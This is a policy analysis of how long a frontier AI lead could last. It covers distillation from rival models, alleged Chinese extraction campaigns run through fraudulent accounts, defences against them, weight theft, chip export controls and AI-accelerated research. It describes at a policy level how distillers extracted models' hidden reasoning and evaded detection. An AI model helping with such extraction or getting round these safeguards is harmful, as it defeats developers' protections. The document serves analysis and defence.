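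Ideas also flow back to the leaders. DeepSeek has published a method of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power and a way to reduce the memory a model needs, and American companies can use both.

### Hiring the leader's staff

Researchers who change jobs take tacit skills with them, along with knowledge of which experiments failed. This probably helps explain why the leading American companies are so close in capability. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

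But staff alone are not enough to catch up quickly. Anthropic took about three years to match GPT-4. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a team from OpenAI, Google and other leading laboratories, and by February 2025 it had a model near the frontier. It also had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, so its staff were not the only reason it caught up.

Staff probably carry less knowledge from the United States to China. Epoch reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. An employee can also pass on secrets without leaving. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

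### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigned to each possible answer.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "The treaty enters into", a teacher might give "force" 90%, "effect" 8% and everything else 2%. In the original form of distillation, training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

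L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v).

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p_S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities during training, so that the student learned more from the unlikely answers.

A rival that buys access to a model usually sees only the text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original method is therefore impossible through such access. The rival instead trains its student to predict the tokens the teacher wrote. For each token y, it minimises

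L = −log p_S(y).

If the teacher wrote "force", the student learns nothing from this example about how likely "effect" was. But the teacher writes each token about as often as its probability implies, so over many examples the average of the second formula approaches the first. The student trains towards the same target, but with less information per token. A rival using this sentence alone would need over 700 samples to estimate the 8% probability of "effect" to within about one percentage point. In practice, students also learn from similar sentences.

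### What the student learns and what it loses

Early attempts to train models on a stronger model's output copied its confident, well-organised style better than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. People rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in their training data.

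DeepSeek's results in January 2025 were much better. It trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them problems that its reasoning model R1 had worked through step by step. Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, at least 27 times as many as in the 2023 experiments. The table shows results for the student models built on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH is an easier set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

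| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on harder problems. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, because each question has four possible answers. The table also understates the size gap between R1 and the largest student, because R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

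These results weaken the 2023 conclusion without overturning it. Models evidently learn much more from step-by-step solutions than from chat answers, at least in mathematics and science. But the student models were also better to begin with. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek added. Distillation drew out and improved abilities in a model that already had a great deal of knowledge, which is roughly what Gudibande and colleagues would have expected. A follower without a good model of its own would gain far less.

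DeepSeek's paper describes training the student models on generated text, although Epoch says in a note that the student models were also trained on R1's probabilities. Going by the paper, a rival with R1's written reasoning could use the same method. That reasoning was easy to get because DeepSeek published the model. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and usually show customers a summary.

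Hiding a model's reasoning may protect a leader less than expected. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which two copies of a student model learned from a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training by reinforcement learning, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse when they had less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. But if this result holds elsewhere, a follower that does its own reinforcement learning can make up for much of what the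 leader hides.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of a leader's abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Savings on a single test can be much larger. On MATH, models distilled from R1 did as well as models that would have needed at least hundreds of times as much initial training, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold.

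His evidence for broader abilities is thin. The American open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

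Ho doubts a tenfold saving for several reasons. A small student model can't hold all of a large teacher model's knowledge, and distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use. Leaders can keep their best models from the public. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, which improves a model by reinforcing its successful attempts at problems.

A saving in computing power can be converted roughly into time. If the leader's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a follower that needs s times less of it saves about

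log s / log g years.

If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year, halving the computing power a follower needs shortens its lag by six months. A fourfold reduction shortens it by a year, and a tenfold reduction by 20 months. These estimates are probably too high, because computing power may not be all that holds the follower back, and they leave out the time spent collecting and training on data.

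A follower also can't start distilling a leader's model until it has access to that model, so distillation alone can't reduce the lag below the time needed to collect the outputs and train on them. But Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a distilled model gives its owner a better starting point for developing the next one, especially as AI does more of the research.

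### The alleged Chinese campaigns

Anthropic bars companies in China from using Claude, and its terms prohibit competitors from training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing so anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the number of companies to seven in September 2026 and made its largest allegation, against Alibaba.

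| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

MiniMax's alleged campaign shows how quickly a follower can react. Anthropic released a new model while it was monitoring the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

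These numbers are large compared with what DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, puts the total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion in Interconnects and thinks this could meaningfully improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. These estimates assume 10,000 tokens or more per exchange, which nobody outside the companies can check.

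The American government has made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, claims that six named companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, and the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

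China denies this. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that when the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese Embassy in Washington called them "pure slander". DeepSeek's researchers had already answered the charge about R1 in their exchange with the reviewers of their paper, which Nature published in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from those models.

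Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. It has not published the underlying records. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked one campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The accusers compete with these companies or want to restrict them. Still, several American developers have independently reported similar campaigns, and they are unlikely to all be wrong about the general pattern.

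### Is distillation the core of Chinese progress?

It is much easier to show that Chinese companies distilled American models than to show that the companies' progress depended on distillation. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

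R1 is the best-documented case, and it counts against the agencies' claim. Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model tried problems, a program checked its answers, and training made successful attempts more likely. This stage used no examples of another model's reasoning, and R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Other laboratories soon used the same general method to get similar improvements on smaller models.

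The dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists American models that it claims DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the list explains little about the original R1. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

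The claim is more plausible for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, though the report's overview doesn't name the company. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model before then, so Fable's outputs could only have shaped the last stages of training.

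Lambert gives a more general reason for doubt. Large-scale reinforcement learning is now a major part of training the best models, and most of its cost comes from generating the model's own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace these, because the model being trained has to learn from its own mistakes. Chinese companies' published research convinces him that they are very good at this kind of training. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to their models' abilities, or that anyone could easily estimate how many months it saves them.

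DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, which is consistent with either explanation. A company that distils each new American model would trail by about that much, and so might a capable company with fewer chips. The most reasonable conclusion is that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, probably more in coding and using software tools than in general knowledge, but that they would still be serious competitors without it.

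### Can leaders stop distillation?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's written reasoning that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Distillers value this reasoning most. The company restricted how it can move between accounts, trained software to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company says it gave up significant revenue because distillers were paying customers.

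Anthropic calls the evidence early, and no outsider has checked it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measures only its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other suppliers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

OpenAI reported an even larger improvement in November. In its tests, simulated attacks recovered a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests cover only attacks that OpenAI thought of, so they don't show how much real distillation has fallen.

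Even if Anthropic's figure is right, what it means for the lag depends on how much data a follower needs. Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak. The table assumes that each request yielded 10,000 useful tokens.

| Data needed | Time at that rate | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, as for R1's students | 3 hours | 1.3 days | 13 days |
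| 100 billion tokens, as estimated for MiniMax | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

A 99% cut would barely delay a follower that wanted one narrow skill. For a follower that wanted a broad copy, it could add more than the whole four-to-eight-month lag, and by then the teacher would be out of date. A 90% cut would add only about a month.

The wide American lead in Artificial Analysis's autumn scores is what we would expect if the defences worked, but a few weeks is too short for missing data to affect new models much.

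Withholding a model altogether is a more reliable defence, since nobody can distil a model they can't use, but the leader then can't sell it. A government that kept a bargaining system for its own diplomats would lose no customers, so it could block distillation more easily than a company can.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets all the capabilities that the leader paid to train into them. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection could transfer in a little over six hours. A careful thief would copy the weights more slowly to avoid notice, but even a month is much less than the time needed to develop such a model.

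Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation Rand. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it can probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional who looks for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
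| 3 | A criminal group or a disloyal employee | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Ordinary security measures are enough for the lower levels, but the higher ones require a developer to keep model weights on isolated machines and severely limit how many people and programs can reach them. A monopoly on a strategic capability would need level 5 security, because a rival state would presumably make stealing the weights a high priority. The Rand report judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, and that getting there would take years and help from governments.

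Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but a successful theft might well stay secret. Weights have leaked in other ways. In February 2023 Meta offered Llama only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Theft could even give a rival the model before the public has it. If the leader tests a finished model for four months before release, a thief who copies it one month in has it three months before the leader's customers. But when the leader's next model arrives, the thief would need to steal again or learn to improve the old copy without the leader's training data and staff. Having the weights would help the thief improve it, since the thief could see all the model's probabilities and use distillation in its original form.

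A state that stole an AI model could start using it within days if it had enough suitable chips, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb from the plans its spies stole.

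## What could make an AI monopoly last longer?

A developer can prolong its lead by keeping its best models to itself, and a government can prolong its own by denying rivals the chips they need to train competing models. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in capability may also grow even when its followers stay the same number of months behind.

### Keeping the best models inside

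Besides blocking distillation, withholding a model can keep rivals from learning that its abilities are possible.

Anthropic was withholding several models in autumn 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found three unreleased models that had finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that all three were better than anything the public had seen. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Anthropic had had the oldest of the three for at least three months and still had not released it. That is close to the estimated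 delay of 114 days for Mythos and shorter than the 218 days for GPT-4. Some models are never released, and METR also found one that Anthropic had kept back since 2022.

One company can't withhold much capability if its competitors keep selling comparable models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. If the report is right, withholding a model protects only the abilities that no model on sale has. Withholding also doesn't stop a competitor that is already building its own equivalent, as OpenAI was when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

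Anthropic withheld its methods too. It had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up its research might give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Competitors now have good reason to look for Anthropic's methods because they know that something works, but they still have to work out what it is.

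The main cost of withholding a model is lost revenue, which would have paid for the next model's chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Revenue growing tenfold a year more than doubles in four months, so if withholding its best models set a company's growth back by four months, its revenue would be less than half what it would otherwise have been. At OpenAI's growth rate, it would be about a third lower. These losses are probably overestimated, because the company could keep selling its older models, although customers who left for a competitor might not come back. At a government laboratory, taxpayers would have to pay for each new model.

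The feedback lost by keeping models internal is harder to quantify. Anthropic's researchers use the internal models every day, so the company quickly learns where the models fail at coding and research. It learns much less about how well they would work in a hospital or a law firm.

### How much the chip gap matters

Chinese developers have far less computing power than the leading American ones, and Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published an estimate that the largest American data-centre companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

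A rough calculation turns a shortage of chips into a lag. Suppose the leader's computing power grows by a factor of g a year, and better methods, which everyone shares, reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of a each year. A follower with s times less computing power is then behind by

log s / log (g × a) years.

If g is 4 and a is 3, a tenfold shortage produces a lag of about eleven months. The measured lag is four to eight months, so Chinese companies seem to make up part of the difference by copying and by using their chips more efficiently. But we can't tell how much from a figure this rough.

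American policy on chips has changed direction several times. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts most of the history.

| Date | Change in American policy | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| 2023 | Adds chips designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licence requirement | Tighter, on paper |
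| May 2025 | Declines to enforce that requirement | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for renting out large amounts of computing power | Tighter |

The H200 was still very useful, though it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Modern War Institute notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips mainly used chips of the same generation when the White House made its decision. The American government took 25% of the sales revenue. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, though some may not have arrived. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling H200s to China, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.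 Its chief executive was briefly out of office at the time, so the decision may not last.

### The rental rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that renting abroad supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. The think tank expected the rented share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

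From 19 November, data centres outside the United States need an American licence to rent Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold. The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 newer ones. These figures agree if each newer chip counts as a little over two H100s. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

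The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much the lag would grow if China lost these supplies and replaced none of them. The last column counts only growth in chips, not better methods, so the delay it shows is longer.

| Supply lost | Share of China's AI computing power | Extra lag, with better methods | Extra lag, chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, 2026 | 24% | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |
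| Rented chips, forecast for the end of 2027 | 33% | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| Rented and smuggled chips, 2026 | 46% | 3 months | 5.3 months |

Tom's Hardware reported in November that China's lag, then between three and six months, might grow to nine. It gave no source or method for that figure, and it attributed the growth to the distillation crackdown as well as the chip shortage. Nine months is still plausible, because Mint puts the existing lag at roughly six months, and losing both rented and smuggled chips would add about three. Losing only the rented chips would probably leave China seven or eight months behind.

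The effect on particular companies could be larger. Moonshot depends heavily on chips abroad, and a source told Reuters that it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses them all. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until the middle of 2027. A company's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is about

(lag on release day) + (interval between releases) / 2.

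If each new Moonshot model is four months behind on the day it comes out, doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve would raise the company's average lag from seven months to ten. Z.ai is also late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. It had planned to release the model in November, but the new rule may delay it until early 2027 or later.

### Will the controls hold?

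Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted by Mint, thinks the rule would be a big change even with "half-hearted enforcement". The main loophole is an exemption for ordinary commercial uses such as social media. Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in Malaysia for their shops and apps, but they also develop advanced AI, and an inspector might struggle to tell which purpose a given chip is being used for.

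Smuggling could also increase as renting gets harder. In one American prosecution, an official who visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check a company's servers was shown dummies bearing stickers peeled off the real machines. The indictment alleges that the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The United States had only eight officers worldwide doing such checks in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, still not many for an industry this size.

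Political support may be the weakest point of export controls. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributes the November rule to a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, according to VOA. A policy adopted because of a controversy could easily change once people lose interest in the controversy, and Washington dropped its worldwide licence requirement after four months. For export controls to prolong an American monopoly for years, several administrations would have to maintain them.

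### How China could catch up anyway

Chinese companies could switch to Chinese chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware and released it in June 2026. The model was soon among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model on domestic chips, but it doesn't establish that LongCat is at the frontier, because usage partly reflects price. DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips.

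The difficulty is that each Chinese chip does much less. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at low precision | 2 petaflops | 35 to 50 petaflops | 18 to 25 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 |
| Speed of reading memory | 4 TB a second | 19 to 22 TB a second | about 5 |

China would need around twenty Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's on raw speed, and about five on work limited by memory. It has the electricity to run many inefficient chips. Modern War Institute reports that China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast. But it also needs enough chips, and a source close to Moonshot told Reuters that computing capacity within China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

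Companies can also cope with a chip shortage by using more efficient methods. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Companies short of chips have the strongest reasons to look for such efficiency gains. Epoch AI points out, however, that these gains narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a leader with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage, and some discoveries, including the transformer, help more at larger scale.

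Gul's main argument is that China has dozens of companies developing serious models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up most of the American frontier. If one or two Chinese companies fail, others can take their place. Having so many developers also makes progress harder to foresee, since few people were watching a food-delivery company for AI progress. So a long gap between Moonshot's releases would matter less for China if another company released a good model in the meantime. But having many companies gives little protection against a shortage that affects them all, and dividing scarce chips among dozens of developers leaves each with fewer for a very large training run.

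In the longer run, China's position depends on how many good chips it can make. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was much less sure about later years.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Suppose that once AI reaches a certain level of capability, it makes its developer's research k times as fast. A simple model shows how this affects a follower.

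Measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, so that each developer at first gains one unit a month. The leader reaches the critical level in month 0 and then gains k units a month. The follower is L months behind, so it continues at the old pace until it reaches the same level in month L. Until then, the capability gap in month t is

G(t) = L + (k − 1) × t.

If the follower is L months behind and the leader's progress speeds up by a factor of k, the gap grows to k × L after L months. If the follower then speeds up just as much, the gap stops growing. With a lag of eight months and a fourfold speed-up, the gap grows from 8 to 32 months of progress at the original pace and stays there. The follower is still only eight calendar months behind, because the leader now makes that much progress in eight months.

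A follower that can't speed up as much will also fall further behind in time. Say that its new pace is m units a month. It reaches the level that the leader had τ months after speeding up in month L + (k/m) × τ, so its lag at that level is

L + (k/m − 1) × τ.

If the follower manages only half the leader's new pace, k/m is 2 and the lag is L + τ. The lag then grows by one month for every month that the leader advances after the speed-up.

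| Leader reaches a level in | Follower at the same pace | Follower at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 8 (lag 8) | Month 8 (lag 8) |
| Month 6 | Month 14 (lag 8) | Month 20 (lag 14) |
| Month 12 | Month 20 (lag 8) | Month 32 (lag 20) |

The half-pace case is realistic for a follower that is short of chips, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may be able to use more of these AI researchers than their competitors, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

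The model assumes that a single number can describe capability, that the speed-up comes all at once, and that neither developer runs out of improvements to make. If the leader hits a ceiling, a follower that has sped up equally will reach the same ceiling L months later, and the capability gap will disappear. If each better model speeds up research further, the gap will keep growing even though the lag stays the same.

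It also assumes that the follower has to build its own research AI. Withholding matters most here, because a developer that sells an AI good enough to speed up research helps its competitors catch up. If the leader in the example put its model on sale in month 0 and the follower immediately used it to do research at the faster pace, the follower would need only two months to cover the eight months of old-pace progress it was missing, so its lag would fall from eight months to two. If the leader waited four months before selling, the lag would fall to five months.

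### Is the speed-up under way?

METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress was about 2 times as fast, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with research. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it had lasted.

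Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause. In August, the company judged that it had not met this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic conceded in its filing to sell shares that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has.

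The biggest weakness of METR's conclusion is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. The measured speed-up also covers only one company and relies on tests, where progress may be easier to accelerate than on messier work. Epoch AI's index of public models has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious doubling of that pace. Both findings can be true, since Anthropic's best models were not public, but the case for a speed-up then depends heavily on models that few people have seen.

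OpenAI's figures also show AI doing more of the research, but they don't measure how much faster research is going overall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the process.

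Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than any estimate of overall progress. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. People may well overrate a tool they like. In a METR (2026) survey about AI use at work, respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had doubts about the size of even those figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when Mythos was new, says it was very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as making all its staff work four times as fast.

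Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used the amount of code merged, rather than self-reports, to estimate how much AI coding tools help researchers. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies the tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. The result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

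A very large gain for each researcher is still compatible with a modest one overall. As Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains, AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips, and good ideas get harder to find. If a fraction f of the development time is work that AI makes x times as fast, and the rest is waiting for experiments, then the whole process becomes

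1 / (1 − f + f/x)

times as fast. With x at 12, progress doubles if f is about 55%. Even infinitely fast researchers would then make it only 2.2 times as fast, unless the company also bought more chips or found ways to run fewer experiments. On this view, Anthropic might be near the limit of what AI assistance can do with a given number of chips. METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration and found no evidence of significant ones, so the limit is probably higher than this simple formula implies.

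Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the twofold speed-up as a sign that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. That extrapolates a long way from about a year of data. A one-off doubling would have a more limited effect. If a follower starts six months behind and later speeds up by the same amount, the capability gap would peak at 12 months of progress at the old pace, or about 8 to 18 months across METR's full range of speed-ups.

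## Would bargaining, forecasting and verification tools spread as fast as the models beneath them?

Forecasting and bargaining tools would probably spread almost as fast as the models they run on, because the software around the model takes only weeks or months to write. A verification tool could take years longer to spread if it depends on sensors that a follower lacks or on another government's consent. Nobody has directly measured a lag for any of these tools, so the times in this table are inferences from tournaments, experiments and older technologies.

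| Part of the tool | How a follower could get it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Buy it, download an equivalent or train one | None if it is on sale, otherwise about four to eight months |
| Surrounding software | Write it or copy a published version | Weeks to months |
| Private data | Collect, buy or steal it | A day after a leak, otherwise years or never |
| Sensors | Buy commercial data or build a network | Days for commercial images, years for satellites |
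| Trained users | Practise with a working tool | Months to years |
| Acceptance by others | Negotiate | Years, or never |

A follower can work on the model, software, data and sensors at the same time, but its staff can't practise until they have a working tool. The lag for a tool that needs no one else's consent is therefore roughly

L = max(L_model, L_software, L_data, L_sensors) + training time.

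Suppose a follower needs six months to get the model, three months to write the software, three years to collect the data and six months to train its staff. It is three and a half years behind if the tool is useless without the data, but only one year behind if the tool works nearly as well without that data.

### Who has a leading forecasting system?

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events. About half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the startup Cassi AI ranked highest, and the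 group also included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On an early ranking based only on the data-series questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters, and the top three came from another startup, Torchcast.

At least one strong forecasting method is public. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) describes a system that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and updates both as it finds more. He claims it achieved state-of-the-art results on ForecastBench.

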